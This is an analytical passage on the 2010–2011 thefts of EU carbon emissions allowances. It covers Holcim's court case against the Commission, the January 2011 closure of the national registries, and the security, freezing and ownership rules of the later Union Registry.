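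The General Court dismissed the claim on 18 September 2014. It held that confidentiality was the general rule and that courts must interpret the exceptions narrowly. It also held that the Brussels judge was not a law enforcement authority, because the judge was hearing an urgent civil application, not investigating a crime. The CJEU upheld these conclusions on 7 April 2016.

Holcim had tried to get around Article 10 by citing the Kyoto rules, which required registries to publish non-confidential information about units and transactions. The CJEU replied that Kyoto units and EU allowances were different in nature, because states used Kyoto units to meet their treaty targets, while allowances belonged to firms and served a commercial purpose. The two categories did overlap, since each allowance for 2008 to 2012 was also a unit of its country's Kyoto budget. But the Kyoto rule covered only non-confidential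 information, so it would have been a weak basis for revealing data that EU law kept secret.

The General Court justified secrecy by saying that an allowance market could not exist without it. The argument has some merit, since a power company's transfers can show competitors how it is trading. It is weaker when a victim asks only who holds its own stolen allowances, which it can identify by serial number. Telling Holcim would have revealed a few firms' purchases, and those firms might have had good reason to want the matter settled.

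### Holcim's best argument

Holcim's strongest complaint was about the combined effect of the rules. Secrecy protected the thieves and everyone who bought from them, while the owner could learn nothing without help from a public authority. As the Commission interpreted the rules, it could only close the whole system or do nothing. Holcim's 1.6 million allowances were less than 0.1% of the roughly two billion that states issued each year, and freezing them would have disturbed the market far less than the general closure of January 2011.

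Holcim also alleged that the Commission had blocked other firms' stolen allowances in early 2010, after the phishing attacks. If true, this would have undermined the Commission's claim that it had no such power. The courts never examined the allegation. The CJEU said Holcim had not made the equal-treatment argument in its original application, and that in any case an appeal could not reopen questions of fact.

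The courts replied that no provision gave the Commission the power Holcim wanted, so the Commission could not be at fault for failing to use it. On secrecy, they said that the authorities listed in Article 10 were free to pass the data to a victim, who could use it to sue for the allowances even without a freeze.

Holcim also argued, as a fallback, that the EU should compensate it even if the Commission had acted lawfully. The General Court rejected this claim because Holcim had not shown the unusual and special damage it would require. Szabo reported that the CJEU rejected all 13 grounds of appeal and ordered Holcim to pay the Commission's costs.

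### How well the route through prosecutors worked

The courts' answer is sound as a reading of the regulation, but it gave Holcim little practical protection. The allowances crossed several borders within hours of the theft. OLAF delivered the data 142 days after the theft, 23 days before the surrender deadline. Even if the prosecutors had passed everything to Holcim at once, the company would have had only those 23 days to search 300 gigabytes of records, find the holders and persuade courts in several countries to act.

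The recoveries do not show that the route worked either. Holcim had got back about 600,000 allowances by 15 December 2010, almost four months before OLAF sent the data, so the data led to the return of at most about 95,000 more, or 6% of what the thieves took. Article 10 may still have helped recover the first 600,000, because national administrators could share information with each other and with the police much sooner. Stephens Scown's *Confidentiality and European Emissions Trading*, a law firm's summary of the 2014 judgment, says these 600,000 were the allowances sent to Liechtenstein.

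The Commission was responsible for only part of the delay. Romanian prosecutors sent their request 47 days after Holcim's complaint. They sent it through the Belgian authorities, although Article 10 allowed a law enforcement authority to ask the central administrator or any registry administrator for data directly. The prosecutors may have chosen the slower route because they also wanted the Commission to stop transfers, which a data request could not do. Another 86 days passed before OLAF replied.

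Holcim had also lost time. It wrote to the Commission eight days after the theft, so even an immediate freeze would have come too late to stop the thieves from reselling the allowances. Whoever held them by then would have been unable to use them, possibly an industrial firm that had bought them on an exchange and needed them by April.

Freezing allowances on the owner's word would let a dishonest seller report a theft after being paid, leaving an honest buyer unable to use what it had bought. This is a serious objection, and it gave BlueNext some reason to wait for official confirmation. But a short freeze that a court could lift would only keep the allowances in existence until somebody decided who owned them. Without a freeze, other firms could surrender Holcim's allowances while Holcim was still trying to find out where they were.

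The delay also reduced what Holcim stood to recover. By October 2014 the price of allowances had fallen, and the 905,000 missing ones were worth about €5.1 million, according to Szabo. That was less than 40% of their value on the day of the theft.

### The claim against the Romanian agency

Holcim also sued Romania's National Environmental Protection Agency over the theft from the national registry. CemNet reported that Holcim filed a claim for €1 million in November 2011, within the one-year deadline under Romanian law, and said it might change the amount later. The civil court suspended the case until prosecutors finished their criminal investigation. Carbon Pulse's *Holcim launches appeal with EU’s top court over 2010 EUA thefts* (2015) reported that the case had reopened by May 2015.

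*LafargeHolcim to appeal Romanian court's dismissal of stolen EUA lawsuit* (Szabo, 2015) reports that the Romanian court rejected the claim in July 2015, but does not give the court's reasons. The rule that let administrators rely on a correct username and password would have made the claim difficult, since Holcim reported the theft only after the transfers were complete. Holcim, by then part of LafargeHolcim, appealed in October 2015. The appeal's outcome does not appear to be public.

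## The thefts of January 2011 and the closure of the registries

In January 2011, two months after the theft from Holcim, thieves took about 2.1 million allowances from accounts in Austria, the Czech Republic and Greece. On 19 January the Commission responded by stopping transfers in every national registry. The first registries reopened after about two weeks and the last after three months. Spot trading stayed weak even where registries had reopened, because buyers could not tell which allowances were stolen.

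### The Austrian reserve account

The first theft took place on 10 January. According to Energia.gr's *Austria* (2011), which reports a statement by the Austrian registry, the thieves obtained login details through phishing e-mails. They moved 488,141 allowances, worth about €7 million, out of a reserve account. No company lost anything. HFW's *Are you a victim of stolen carbon credits* identifies the account as the Austrian government's. Meanwhile, a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer system with requests until it stops responding, paralysed the registry.

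The Austrian registry locked all accounts and disconnected from the EU and UN logs, as International Business Times' *Austrian emissions registry shut due to hacking* (2011) reported. By 21 January it had traced the allowances to Sweden and Liechtenstein, which froze the accounts holding them. Unlike Holcim, the registry could ask its counterparts abroad for transaction data.

### The Czech registry

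The Czech registry was run by OTE, a company that also runs short-term markets in electricity and gas. According to OTE's account in Lopatka (2011), *Czechs say to track, invalidate stolen CO2 permits*, police received a bomb threat against its building at 12:30 on 18 January, and staff had to leave and run the system from a back-up site for several hours. OTE believed the theft happened between noon that day and the next morning. Carney and Torello (2011), in *EU Says $38 Million Lost in Carbon-Trading Theft*, reported that police searched the building for five hours and found no explosives.

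Blackstone Global Ventures, a carbon trader in the Czech city of Brno with no connection to the New York investment firm, discovered the theft at about 8:00 on 19 January, when its staff checked their account and found 475,000 allowances missing. According to Forest Trends' *Carbon Crooks Arrested in Romania?* (2011), Blackstone and its brokers warned every trader they knew, but OTE had to search its records by hand for the serial numbers and did not supply them until the end of the day. Blackstone's portfolio manager, Nikos Tornikidis, said the thieves had already sold the allowances around midday on 18 January.

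OTE then found that 1.3 million allowances were missing from six accounts, and later reduced the number of accounts to five. The power company CEZ (2011) announced on 27 January that it had lost 700,000 allowances in two transfers. CEZ and Blackstone therefore accounted for about 90% of the Czech losses between them.

How the thieves got in is still unclear. In CBS News' *Hackers Hit Market for Carbon Trading*, Tornikidis said that somebody had changed the contact details on Blackstone's account, which only a registry administrator should have been able to do. CEZ's statement mentions an alleged attack on the core of OTE's information system. Both accounts suggest a break-in at the registry itself, though both come from victims who wanted OTE to pay. In the earlier thefts, the thieves used account holders' passwords.

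Krukowska and Carr (2011) reported in *Carbon-Allowance Thieves Force EU to Boost Security* that OTE had planned to introduce a second login code, sent to the user's mobile phone, on 19 January, the day after the attack. Forest Trends concluded that the thieves knew about the upgrade and that it would have made the theft impossible. The timing does suggest inside knowledge, but the upgrade might not have stopped them, because thieves who could change account details might also have replaced the phone number that received the code. OTE installed the new login before reopening, but insisted that regular checks had found the old system secure enough by the usual standards (OTE, 2011).

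The allowances went first to accounts in Poland, Italy, Estonia, Liechtenstein and Germany, and within three days some had moved on to other countries. By the end of January, Czech authorities had located nearly all of them in the United Kingdom, Germany and Estonia, according to AFP's *Estonians find stolen Czech carbon credits* (2011). Miller's *European Emissions Markets to Reopen Gradually* (2011) reported that they had located only about half. An Estonian official said the account holders in Estonia were foreigners who might not have known the allowances were stolen.

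### The Greek theft and the disputed total

In Greece, thieves robbed the cement maker Halyps. HFW dates the theft to 18 January and puts the loss at 300,000 allowances. A Halyps spokeswoman quoted in Aggbusiness' *Halyps carbon permits stolen by hackers* (2012) valued the loss at about €4.4 million, which would be roughly 300,000 allowances at the prices of the time. The Greek-issued blocks in GreenX's list of suspect allowances add up to exactly 320,000.

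| Date | Registry | Owner | Allowances taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Austria | Austrian government | 488,141 |
| 18–19 January | Czech Republic | CEZ | 700,000 |
| 18–19 January | Czech Republic | Blackstone Global Ventures | 475,000 |
| 18–19 January | Czech Republic | Other account holders | about 131,000 |
| Probably 18 January | Greece | Halyps | 300,000 to 320,000 |

These figures add up to about 2.1 million allowances, worth some €30 million. The total is consistent with the Commission's 21 January estimate of roughly two million allowances.

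Several reports put the total at more than three million allowances because they include those stolen from Holcim. HFW, for example, says thieves took one million from Holcim's Romanian account on 18 January 2011. That date must be wrong, because ICIS Heren had reported the theft on 15 December 2010. *Five EU emissions registries to reopen Friday* (Cundy and Nicholls, 2011) also includes Romania in its total.

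Some lists of robbed registries also include Poland and Estonia, though neither seems to have announced a loss of its own. A Commission spokeswoman, quoted in Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011), named both among five countries that had reported attacks. The Czech allowances passed through both countries, and Forest Trends' sources said that the suspect allowances had only passed through some of the registries that early reports described as robbed.

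### What the Commission stopped

The Commission suspended transfers at 19:00 on 19 January, initially for one week. Its *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011) attributed the suspension to repeated security breaches over the previous two months.

Account holders could no longer send allowances or Kyoto units to another account, at home or abroad. But governments could still issue the year's allowances, and operators could still report their emissions and surrender allowances. In a set of questions and answers republished by Mondo Visione, the Commission denied that it had shut down the carbon market, pointing out that spot trade had made up less than a fifth of the market in 2010.

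The suspension also stopped stolen allowances from being moved while investigators looked for them. The Commission could not freeze particular allowances, but it could temporarily freeze all of them.

### The conditions for reopening

On 21 January the member states unanimously backed the suspension, and three days later they agreed on minimum security requirements. The European Commission's *Statement on the suspension of the EU ETS national registries* (2011) explains that each state had to submit an independent report confirming that its registry met these requirements. The Commission then reviewed the report and announced the registry's reopening at least 24 hours ahead.

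The requirements were confidential, and the Commission said only that they resembled the rules for electronic banking. They probably included a second login check, such as a code sent to a mobile phone or an identification device, since Krukowska and Carr reported that about half of the member states lacked such a check and that the Commission was about to ask for extra procedures of this kind.

The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), which represents firms in the market, wanted the requirements published. It argued that traders needed to know whether the registries were making more than a quick and cheap repair, according to ICIS Heren's *First registries to open mid-week* (2011). Isra-Mart's *Europe Ends Three-Month Curbs on Carbon Registries After Hacking Thefts* (2011) reports the EU's reply that publication could mean "educating the gangsters". Secrecy makes sense for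 the methods a registry uses to detect intruders, but it protects much less when applied to a second login code, which any account holder would see on the first attempt to log in.

In February 2010, after the phishing attacks, the member states approved security guidelines proposed by the Commission, but 14 of the 27 still fell short in January 2011, according to Agence Europe. A Commission spokeswoman told Forest Trends that the missing measures would have cost less than $10,000 per country. That is less than $140,000 for all 14, compared with about $40 million for the stolen allowances. The suspension let the Commission put pressure on states in a way the guidelines had not, because firms could not trade through a state's registry until the state improved its security.

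### Three months of reopenings

The Commission missed its original reopening date of 26 January. AFP's *EU extends hacker-induced emissions trading halt* (2011) quotes a spokeswoman explaining, "Security comes before trading." The European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011) named the first five registries to reopen, and later notices in the same series announced the rest.

| Reopened in 2011 | Registries | Running total |
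|---|---|---|
| 4 February | France, Germany, Netherlands, Slovakia, United Kingdom | 5 |
| 11 February | Portugal | 6 |
| 16 February | Spain | 7 |
| 24 February | Belgium, Estonia, Luxembourg | 10 |
| 4 March | Bulgaria, Ireland, Norway | 13 |
| 7 March | Austria, Poland | 15 |
| 21 March | Finland, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden | 19 |
| 24 March | Czech Republic, Italy | 21 |
| 30 March | Greece, Latvia | 23 |
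| 4 April | Denmark | 24 |
| 20 April | Cyprus, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Malta | 29 |

Iceland had the thirtieth registry, but it was not yet operating, as the European Commission's *EU ETS Registries* (2011) explains.

The main exchanges were in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, so most of the spot market could in principle resume on 4 February. Hungary and Lithuania reopened late, so operators there that were short of allowances could not receive any they bought until 20 April, ten days before they had to surrender them.

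### Spot trading stops while futures trading grows

Futures trading continued without difficulty. Average daily volume on ICE, the main futures exchange, rose from 10.4 million tonnes in the week of 10 January to 12.5 million two weeks later, according to ICIS Heren's *Carbon market liquidity holds up, despite risks* (2011). Most buyers of futures would not receive their allowances until December, and traders expected investigators to have found and frozen the stolen ones by then. The price of December 2011 futures rose from €14.38 at the time of the thefts to €15 by 1 February, which Miller's report attributes to cold weather and unrest in Egypt.

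The spot market stopped for 15 days. Point Carbon analysts, quoted in Isra-Mart's *Carbon spot trading resumes, but volumes remain in doldrums* (2011), estimated that about €110 million of trade had been lost by 4 February. At €14.50 per allowance, that is about 690,000 allowances on each of eleven trading days. Miller puts normal spot trade at two million allowances a day, which would make the lost trade about €320 million.

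Both sums measure the value of sales that did not take place, not the losses from the closure, since a firm that could not sell allowances in January still owned them and could sell them later. Dealers did lose their profit margins on those sales. If they typically earned 1.8% of the purchase price, as Winnington had on Armstrong's stolen allowances, they lost between €2 million and €6 million, much less than the €30 million the thieves took.

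Other costs are harder to estimate. Germany cancelled an auction of 300,000 allowances on 1 February. CME Group (2011), a US exchange operator, told its clients that force majeure still applied to deliveries due under contracts of 19 January. This rule excuses failures caused by events outside a firm's control. Every state also had to pay for its security report and any upgrades, and some operators presumably had to borrow money they would otherwise have raised by selling allowances.

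Few buyers returned after the registries reopened. By 13:00 on 4 February, traders on BlueNext had traded only 25,000 allowances, compared with hundreds of thousands on a typical day. The Leipzig exchange had no spot trades. Sellers had to offer allowances well below the futures price to find a buyer.

### Incomplete lists of serial numbers

Buyers struggled mainly because nobody had published a complete list of the stolen allowances. The Czech and Greek registries published serial numbers, as did Blackstone and Holcim, and the Italian registry had published lists of suspect blocks in November 2010. But none of the public sources GreenX lists is from Austria. The Commission refused to publish a central list, saying it had no legal authority to do so and that the robbed registries had not given it complete information.

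GreenX combined the available lists into a single list of 162 blocks, containing almost three million allowances. The blocks ranged in size from 40 to 500,000 allowances, and 17 states had issued the allowances in them. A buyer therefore could not protect itself by refusing allowances issued by the countries where the thefts occurred. It had to compare every block it received with the list, and it could still receive stolen allowances missing from the list.

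Many firms preferred not to buy allowances because the original owners of stolen ones might claim them back. Louis Redshaw, head of environmental markets at Barclays Capital, one of the most active traders, told Cundy and Nicholls that the bank would not buy spot allowances from intermediaries or take delivery from a futures exchange until the matter was resolved.

The exchanges tried to keep suspect allowances out. BlueNext said it would filter them out before restarting its spot market. It also proposed that members who had bought allegedly stolen allowances put them in an "isolation account" until their ownership was settled, as Krukowska and Carr reported. On 10 March, ICE limited the types of allowances that sellers could deliver, according to HFW. GreenX still had not restarted its daily contract in mid-March because there was no complete list of serial numbers, as CME Clearing's *Further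 Continuation of Suspension of Trading* (2011) explains.

### The dispute over reopening

OTE strongly opposed the reopening of the British and German registries on 4 February, because many of the Czech allowances were there. Its chairman, Jiří Šťastný, told ICIS Heren that neither country could freeze them at the time (*Stolen EUAs could re-trade from German and UK registries*, 2011). He warned in the AFP report that if the registries reopened, the allowances would start moving again and the investigators' work would be wasted.

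The Commission answered that a registry could reopen once it was secure against new attacks, even if it held stolen allowances. As in Holcim's case, it left the recovery of stolen allowances to national law. This was consistent with the legal basis of the suspension, which allowed the Commission to protect the system but not to help owners recover their property. Owners therefore lost the benefit of the freeze before anyone had resolved their claims.

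The authorities seem to have acted in time for many of the allowances. On 21 February, OTE announced that, according to the Czech prosecutors, criminal investigators had secured most of them in Estonia and the United Kingdom. OTE did not mention Germany, whose law favoured registered holders.

In London, a private claimant may have obtained information that the Commission had refused to give Holcim. Lawyers told Cundy and Nicholls that a court had ordered the British registry's administrator to disclose details to someone trying to recover stolen allowances, but the administrator did not confirm this.

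### Who got their allowances back

Austria found all of its stolen allowances within eleven days but was slow to get them back. When its prosecutors announced on 31 January that they had "recovered" the allowances, these were still in frozen accounts abroad. The first 237,100 came back from Sweden in early April, after a Swedish court had ordered their confiscation and return (Groendahl and Krukowska, 2011, *Austria Says It Has Got Back 237,100 Frozen CO2 Certificates From Sweden*).

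The remaining 251,041 allowances were in Liechtenstein. ICIS Heren's *Liechtenstein to return stolen EUAs to Austria* (2011) reported in February that Liechtenstein's registry would return them as soon as it and the Austrian registry both reopened. The closure had helped to keep the allowances in place, but it also delayed their return, because Liechtenstein's registry did not reopen until 20 April. An official would not say whether the last buyer had acted in good faith or would receive compensation.

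An unnamed source told Miller that Halyps had recovered allowances worth $2.75 million on 1 February, which would be less than half of its loss. Transfers were still impossible that day, so the authorities had probably secured the allowances but not returned them. ICIS Heren's *Trail of the EUAs stolen in recent hacker attacks* (2011) reported a day later that Halyps described its allowances as frozen somewhere in Europe.

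The Czech victims demanded that OTE compensate them. CEZ compared the registry to a bank, which is responsible for the money its clients deposit. Blackstone argued that nobody had broken into its own computers. OTE could not easily have paid from its registry business, which had tangible assets of about $1.5 million according to Forest Trends, although the company as a whole had net assets of $88 million. Three Czech ministries discussed the claims, and in March the Czech Republic announced that it would replace the 1,175,000 allowances taken from Blackstone and CEZ, which were worth about €20 million at early April prices.

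Holcim received no such offer from Romania, probably because the Romanian registry could blame Holcim for losing its password, whereas the evidence in Prague pointed to the Czech registry's own system. The Czech decision also removed any need for Blackstone and CEZ to sue buyers in several countries.

### Suspects in Romania

Greek police traced the attack on their registry to eight to ten internet addresses in Romania, according to EurActiv's *Greek Police Trace EU Carbon Thieves in Romania* (2011). Miller's source also said the hackers worked from Romania. Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, suspected links with people who had committed carbon-credit fraud before.

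At the end of January, Forest Trends relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that police would announce arrests within days. No announcement of an arrest or conviction for the three thefts seems to have followed. Miller's source claimed that police forces had acted within four hours of the thefts, but this does not fit the Czech case, where nobody noticed that Blackstone's allowances were missing until the next morning.

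### Why a small theft stopped the market

The thieves took a very small share of the total supply. The Commission put the loss at less than 0.02% of the allowances in circulation, which makes sense only if the Commission counted all of the roughly ten billion allowances for 2008 to 2012. The loss was about 0.1% of the annual cap, which Cedrec gives as 2.08 billion tonnes, so Groendahl and Krukowska's figure of 0.01% is wrong.

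Buyers on the spot market ran a much higher risk of receiving stolen allowances than the stolen share of the cap suggests, because most allowances were not for sale on any given day. The 2.1 million stolen allowances equalled one to three days of normal spot trading, and the thieves sold quickly on that market.

Dealers could not absorb much of that risk. At a price of €14.50, a dealer with Winnington's margin of about 23 cents per allowance would lose money overall if it had to give up more than 1.6% of the allowances it bought without compensation. It could not protect itself by checking serial numbers while the lists were incomplete, so it made sense to stop buying altogether.

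The Commission closed all the registries because they were linked. If it had closed only the Czech registry, the stolen allowances could still have been transferred through the countries they had already reached. Thieves could also have attacked any of the other registries with weak logins and sold the stolen allowances anywhere in the system. The Commission had no power to block particular allowances, so it had good reason to stop all transfers for the first few days.

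The long closure of the weaker registries is also defensible, because those states had ignored a year of warnings. But better logins could prevent only new thefts. On 19 April, the day before the last registries reopened, Isra-Mart reported that legal uncertainty about the allowances already stolen was still keeping investors away from spot trading.

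## The single Union Registry and its security rules

In 2012 the EU replaced the national registries with one system, the Union Registry, which the Commission runs. The EU had decided on this before the first thefts, but the thefts shaped the new registry's rules on how many people must approve a transfer, how long it takes, who can stop it and who owns the allowances afterwards.

### A plan older than the thefts

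The EU agreed on a single registry in Directive 2009/29/EC of 23 April 2009, nine months before the phishing attacks on the German registry. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.6.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2023) recounts this history. The old rules continued to apply until the end of 2012, but all allowances issued from 1 January 2012 had to be held in the new registry. On 7 October 2010, almost six weeks before the theft from Holcim, the Commission adopted Regulation 920/2010, its first rules for the Union Registry. The regulation also replaced the old central log with the European Union Transaction Log (EUTL).

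The main security rules came later, in Regulation 1193/2011 of 18 November 2011. In a May 2013 user guide, the European Commission said that security had become a priority after the frauds of 2010 and 2011. The guide listed a second login check, approval by a second person, a list of trusted receiving accounts, a delay before most transfers, and powers to freeze allowances.

Regulation 389/2013 replaced the 2011 text in May 2013, mainly to change how firms could use international credits. Since 1 January 2021 the rules have come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019), which the Commission has amended several times. The 2023 amendment added a rule for large transfers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1253* (2025) gave firms more time to undo a mistaken surrender, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/109* (2026) dealt only with states' own climate targets.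 Neither changed the delays, the freezing powers or the rules on ownership.

### What stayed with the member states

The Commission operates the software, the database and the log. Its Director-General for Climate Action serves as central administrator under the *Commission Decision of 23 June 2025*. Each member state still appoints a national administrator, who opens accounts, checks applicants, approves their representatives and runs a helpdesk.

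Each account also remains under the law and courts of its administrator's country, and the allowances in it count as located there. A transfer from a German account to a French one therefore moves the allowances from German to French jurisdiction, although both accounts are in the same database.

Under this division of work, every account now has the same minimum login security, so thieves can no longer target the registry with the weakest passwords. But administrators still differ in how strictly they check applicants, so a dishonest applicant can look for the one with the loosest checks.

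### Opening an account

The current rules on checking applicants are much more specific than those of 2004. A company that wants a trading account, the type that banks and brokers use, must supply its registration document, a list of directors and proof of VAT registration. It must also show that it has a bank account in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and name its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Each representative must provide an identity document, proof of address and a criminal record certificate.

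The national administrator must verify that all this is "complete, up-to-date, accurate and true". It has 20 working days, compared with ten days under the 2004 rules. It may refuse anyone under investigation for money laundering, fraud involving allowances or a similar crime, or convicted of one in the past five years. The other administrators then receive the names of people refused on these grounds, which makes it harder to try again in another country.

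National differences remain. Each state can choose whether to require traders to live there, have their registered office there or register there for VAT. An administrator who doubts a foreign document can ask a colleague abroad for help, but the colleague may decline. EU auditors later criticised how states opened and monitored accounts.

Checks of this kind would have kept many of the mailbox companies behind the VAT fraud out of the Danish registry. They would not have stopped the resale of Hungary's used credits, because the firms that received and resold those credits had genuine accounts.

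Account information can also go out of date, so account holders must report changes within ten working days, and administrators must review trading accounts at least every three years and operators' accounts at least every five. Until 2025 all account holders also had to confirm their details every year. The amended text requires this only of operators, not traders, whose accounts carousel rings had found most useful.

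### One transfer under the current rules

Suppose a German cement company wants to sell 50,000 allowances to a French trader it has never dealt with. Unless the company has chosen otherwise, it can send allowances only to accounts on its trusted account list, so it must first add the trader's account.

1. At 11:00 on Monday, one of the works' authorised representatives logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a mobile phone. The representative proposes to add the French account to the list.
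2. A second representative approves the change. The registry notifies the works' representatives and the German administrator.
3. At noon on Friday, the fourth working day after the proposal, the French account joins the list.
4. At 14:00 on Friday, the first representative orders the transfer and the second approves it. The approval must be "out of band", meaning that it travels through a separate channel from the website on which the first person placed the order.
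5. The registry runs its automatic checks and executes the transfer at once. It must complete the transfer before 16:00, and from then on the transfer is final.

For later sales to the same buyer, the works needs only the last two steps, which can take minutes. Two people must now act to send allowances to a trusted account, unless the works tells its national administrator in writing that one representative may do so alone. Before 2021, one representative was enough by default.

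The works can instead sign a statement that allows transfers to accounts not on the list. The French trader would then receive the allowances at noon on Tuesday instead of Friday afternoon. A firm that sells rarely, and to a different buyer each time, has a good reason to sign, but a thief who controlled its account would then have to wait about a day instead of four.

### Waiting times

Waiting times depend on the account that sends the allowances and on whether the receiving account is on its list. All times are Central European Time.

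| Sending account | Receiving account | When the transfer happens | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or trader | On the trusted list | At once between 10:00 and 16:00 on working days, otherwise at the next 10:00 opening | No |
| Trader | Not on the list | Noon on the next working day if approved before noon, otherwise noon on the second working day | Until two hours before |
| Operator | Not on the list | Not allowed unless the operator has signed a statement, then as for a trader | Until two hours before |
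| Account that delivers auctioned allowances | Any | As for a trader sending to an account not on the list | Until two hours before |

A midweek transfer to an unlisted account therefore takes between 24 and 48 hours. If the second representative approves it on a Friday afternoon, it waits until noon on Tuesday. Public holidays count as working days unless a member state has excluded them in advance.

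These times replaced a general delay of 26 hours, in which the seller had 24 hours to cancel and the administrator had two more to carry out the cancellation. The shortest wait is now slightly shorter, and a seller whose transfer was approved just before noon has only 22 hours to cancel. But the deadline for cancelling now always falls at 10:00 on a working day, when somebody is likely to be in the office. Adding a trusted account used to take seven days.

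The 2023 amendment lets the central administrator set an amount above which transfers from any type of account can go only to trusted accounts. The preamble says that this "should be mandatory", but the rule only permits it and does not name an amount. Account holders can set lower limits for themselves.

### How the controls would have worked against the thefts

The thieves of January 2010 had only usernames and passwords, so a second login check would have stopped most or all of them. But a thief can also use a fake website to collect the login code and enter it before it expires. A second check also would not have stopped somebody who broke into the registry itself, which the evidence suggests happened in Prague.

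Requiring approval from a second person makes phishing much harder. Armstrong lost its allowances because one employee answered one e-mail. In the German attack, seven of nearly 2,000 users gave away their details. If two representatives of the same firm had each faced that risk independently, the chance that both would be deceived would have been about one in 80,000. The true chance would be higher, because colleagues receive the same training and may trust each other's judgement, but the thieves would probably still have found very few firms where both representatives were deceived. The rule is useless against carousel fraud, since both representatives can belong to the ring.

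With a trusted account list, the thief who entered Holcim's accounts could not have sent 1.6 million allowances directly to new accounts abroad. Adding an account to the list would have taken four working days and a second person's approval. Blackstone Global Ventures would have had less protection, because it was a trader, and traders can send allowances to unlisted accounts.

The delay might have prevented the theft from Blackstone. Its portfolio manager said the thieves had sold its allowances around midday on Tuesday 18 January 2011, and its staff noticed the loss at about 8:00 the next morning. Under the current rules, the allowances would still have been in the account then, and Blackstone could have cancelled the transfer until 10:00 that Wednesday, or until 10:00 on Thursday if the order had come after noon.

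A delay helps only if somebody spots the order in time. The registry sends a notice to every representative, but Blackstone said somebody had changed its contact details. The administrator must now approve any change to a representative's mobile number. Holcim wrote to the Commission eight days after its theft. If nobody at Holcim had read the notices sooner, a delay of one or two days would have made no difference.

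The registry's automatic checks are no better than the old ones at detecting an impostor, so they would pass an order from a thief with two valid logins. Administrators may still treat anyone who has logged in correctly as the registered representative, and may limit their own liability in the terms account holders sign. A robbed firm would therefore find it hard to claim compensation from an administrator, as Holcim did in Romania, unless the system itself was at fault.

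### Who can freeze accounts and allowances

The Commission can now freeze particular allowances, a power it told Holcim it did not have, and national administrators have a similar one.

| What they can stop | Who decides | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative's access | The account's administrator | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person tried to enter other accounts, kept entering wrong passwords or attacked the registry | Until the problem is resolved |
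| All access to an account | The account's administrator | Reasonable grounds to believe that somebody used or will use it for fraud or another serious crime | Four weeks, or longer if the financial intelligence unit orders it |
| Particular allowances in one country's accounts | The national administrator | Suspicion that they were part of a fraudulent or otherwise criminal transaction | Four weeks, or longer if the financial intelligence unit orders it |
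| Particular allowances in any account | The Commission, through the central administrator | The same suspicion | Four weeks |
| The whole registry or part of it | The central administrator | Reasonable suspicion of a security breach or a serious risk of one | The Commission may extend it after five working days |

A financial intelligence unit is the national office that receives reports of suspected money laundering. National law may add grounds for freezing accounts or allowances, and the police can request a freeze on those grounds. If a breach affects one country's accounts, its national administrator must suspend all access to them, so the rest of the market can stay open.

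The power to freeze particular allowances addresses Holcim's main complaint. The Commission can act on a suspicion, without waiting for an automated check to fail, and can freeze the allowances in whichever account holds them. A freeze in November 2010 would have kept other firms from surrendering Holcim's allowances while Holcim looked for them. It would have done little for the treasuries that were victims of carousel fraud, because they had lost tax revenue rather than allowances.

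Four weeks is still short for an international case. The Romanian prosecutors received the data on Holcim's allowances 142 days after the theft. The rule on the Commission's own power has no provision for extending a freeze, so an owner would need a national authority to take over the freeze within the four weeks. That should be possible, since the administrator or the Commission must inform the police of a freeze immediately, but it depends on the authorities in the country where the allowances are now held.

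The time limit also gives honest buyers some protection against a seller who falsely reports a theft after being paid. An account holder can object to the suspension of its account within 30 days. The article on freezing particular allowances includes no such right, so the holder of frozen allowances would have to rely on national law.

A freeze could still cause trouble just before the surrender deadline, now 30 September for most operators. If an administrator has suspended an operator's account during the last ten working days before the deadline, the operator can ask the administrator to surrender allowances on its behalf. This rule covers suspended accounts but does not mention frozen allowances.

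### Who owns an allowance after a transfer

The European Commission made the registry entry "prima facie and sufficient evidence of title". Whoever appears in the registry as the holder counts as the owner unless somebody proves otherwise. Four further rules limit what a robbed owner can do:

- Nobody can undo a completed transfer in the registry, even if it was fraudulent. A court can only order a new transfer in the opposite direction.
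- A claim for the return of allowances cannot concern particular units. The owner can demand the same number of the same kind.
- A buyer who acted in good faith owns the allowances free of any defect in the seller's title.
- The owner keeps its other legal claims, including for damages.

An account holder can ask its administrator to reverse a surrender it made by mistake. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for requesting this from ten working days to thirty. There is no similar procedure for a sale.

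These rules address the problem that kept buyers out of the spot market in early 2011. A bank that bought allowances on an exchange, without reason to suspect they were stolen, would no longer have to fear that Holcim or Blackstone might reclaim them. It would also not need to check their serial numbers against incomplete lists of stolen allowances.

Winnington, which bought Armstrong's stolen allowances, would probably have lost under these rules too. It could hardly claim good faith, because it had deliberately avoided finding out whether its seller owned them. Armstrong could have demanded compensation or 21,000 allowances of the same kind, and the firm that bought the stolen ones from Winnington would have kept them.

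The EU did not define good faith, however, and the European Commission leaves its meaning to national law. Member states' laws can therefore still treat careless buyers differently, as English and German law did. A careless buyer might keep its allowances in one country but lose the equivalent number in another.

The choice between allowances and money matters when the price has changed since the theft. Holcim's missing allowances lost more than 60% of their value between the theft and October 2014, so compensation at the price at the time of the theft would have been worth far more than the same number of allowances. An owner would prefer the allowances if the price had risen.

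Under the 2025 amendment, if a court finds that an operator never belonged in the trading system, the central administrator returns the allowances the operator surrendered, but adjusts their number for inflation and changes in price. For example, an operator that surrendered 10,000 allowances when the inflation-adjusted price was €30 gets back 4,000 if the price is now €75. The rule for stolen allowances has no such adjustment.

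### Hidden serial numbers

Each allowance still has a unique code, but now only registry administrators can see it, and they may pass it to the authorities. The European Commission explains that the lists of stolen allowances published in early 2011 had confused the market, because in some countries the owner of an identifiable allowance could demand it back. The rules now forbid anyone to disclose the serial numbers of stolen allowances.

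This is consistent with the protection of good-faith buyers, who gain nothing from a list of stolen allowances if their title does not depend on it. But it would prevent a firm robbed today from appealing to holders by publishing the serial numbers of its stolen allowances, as Holcim did. The firm would depend entirely on the authorities.

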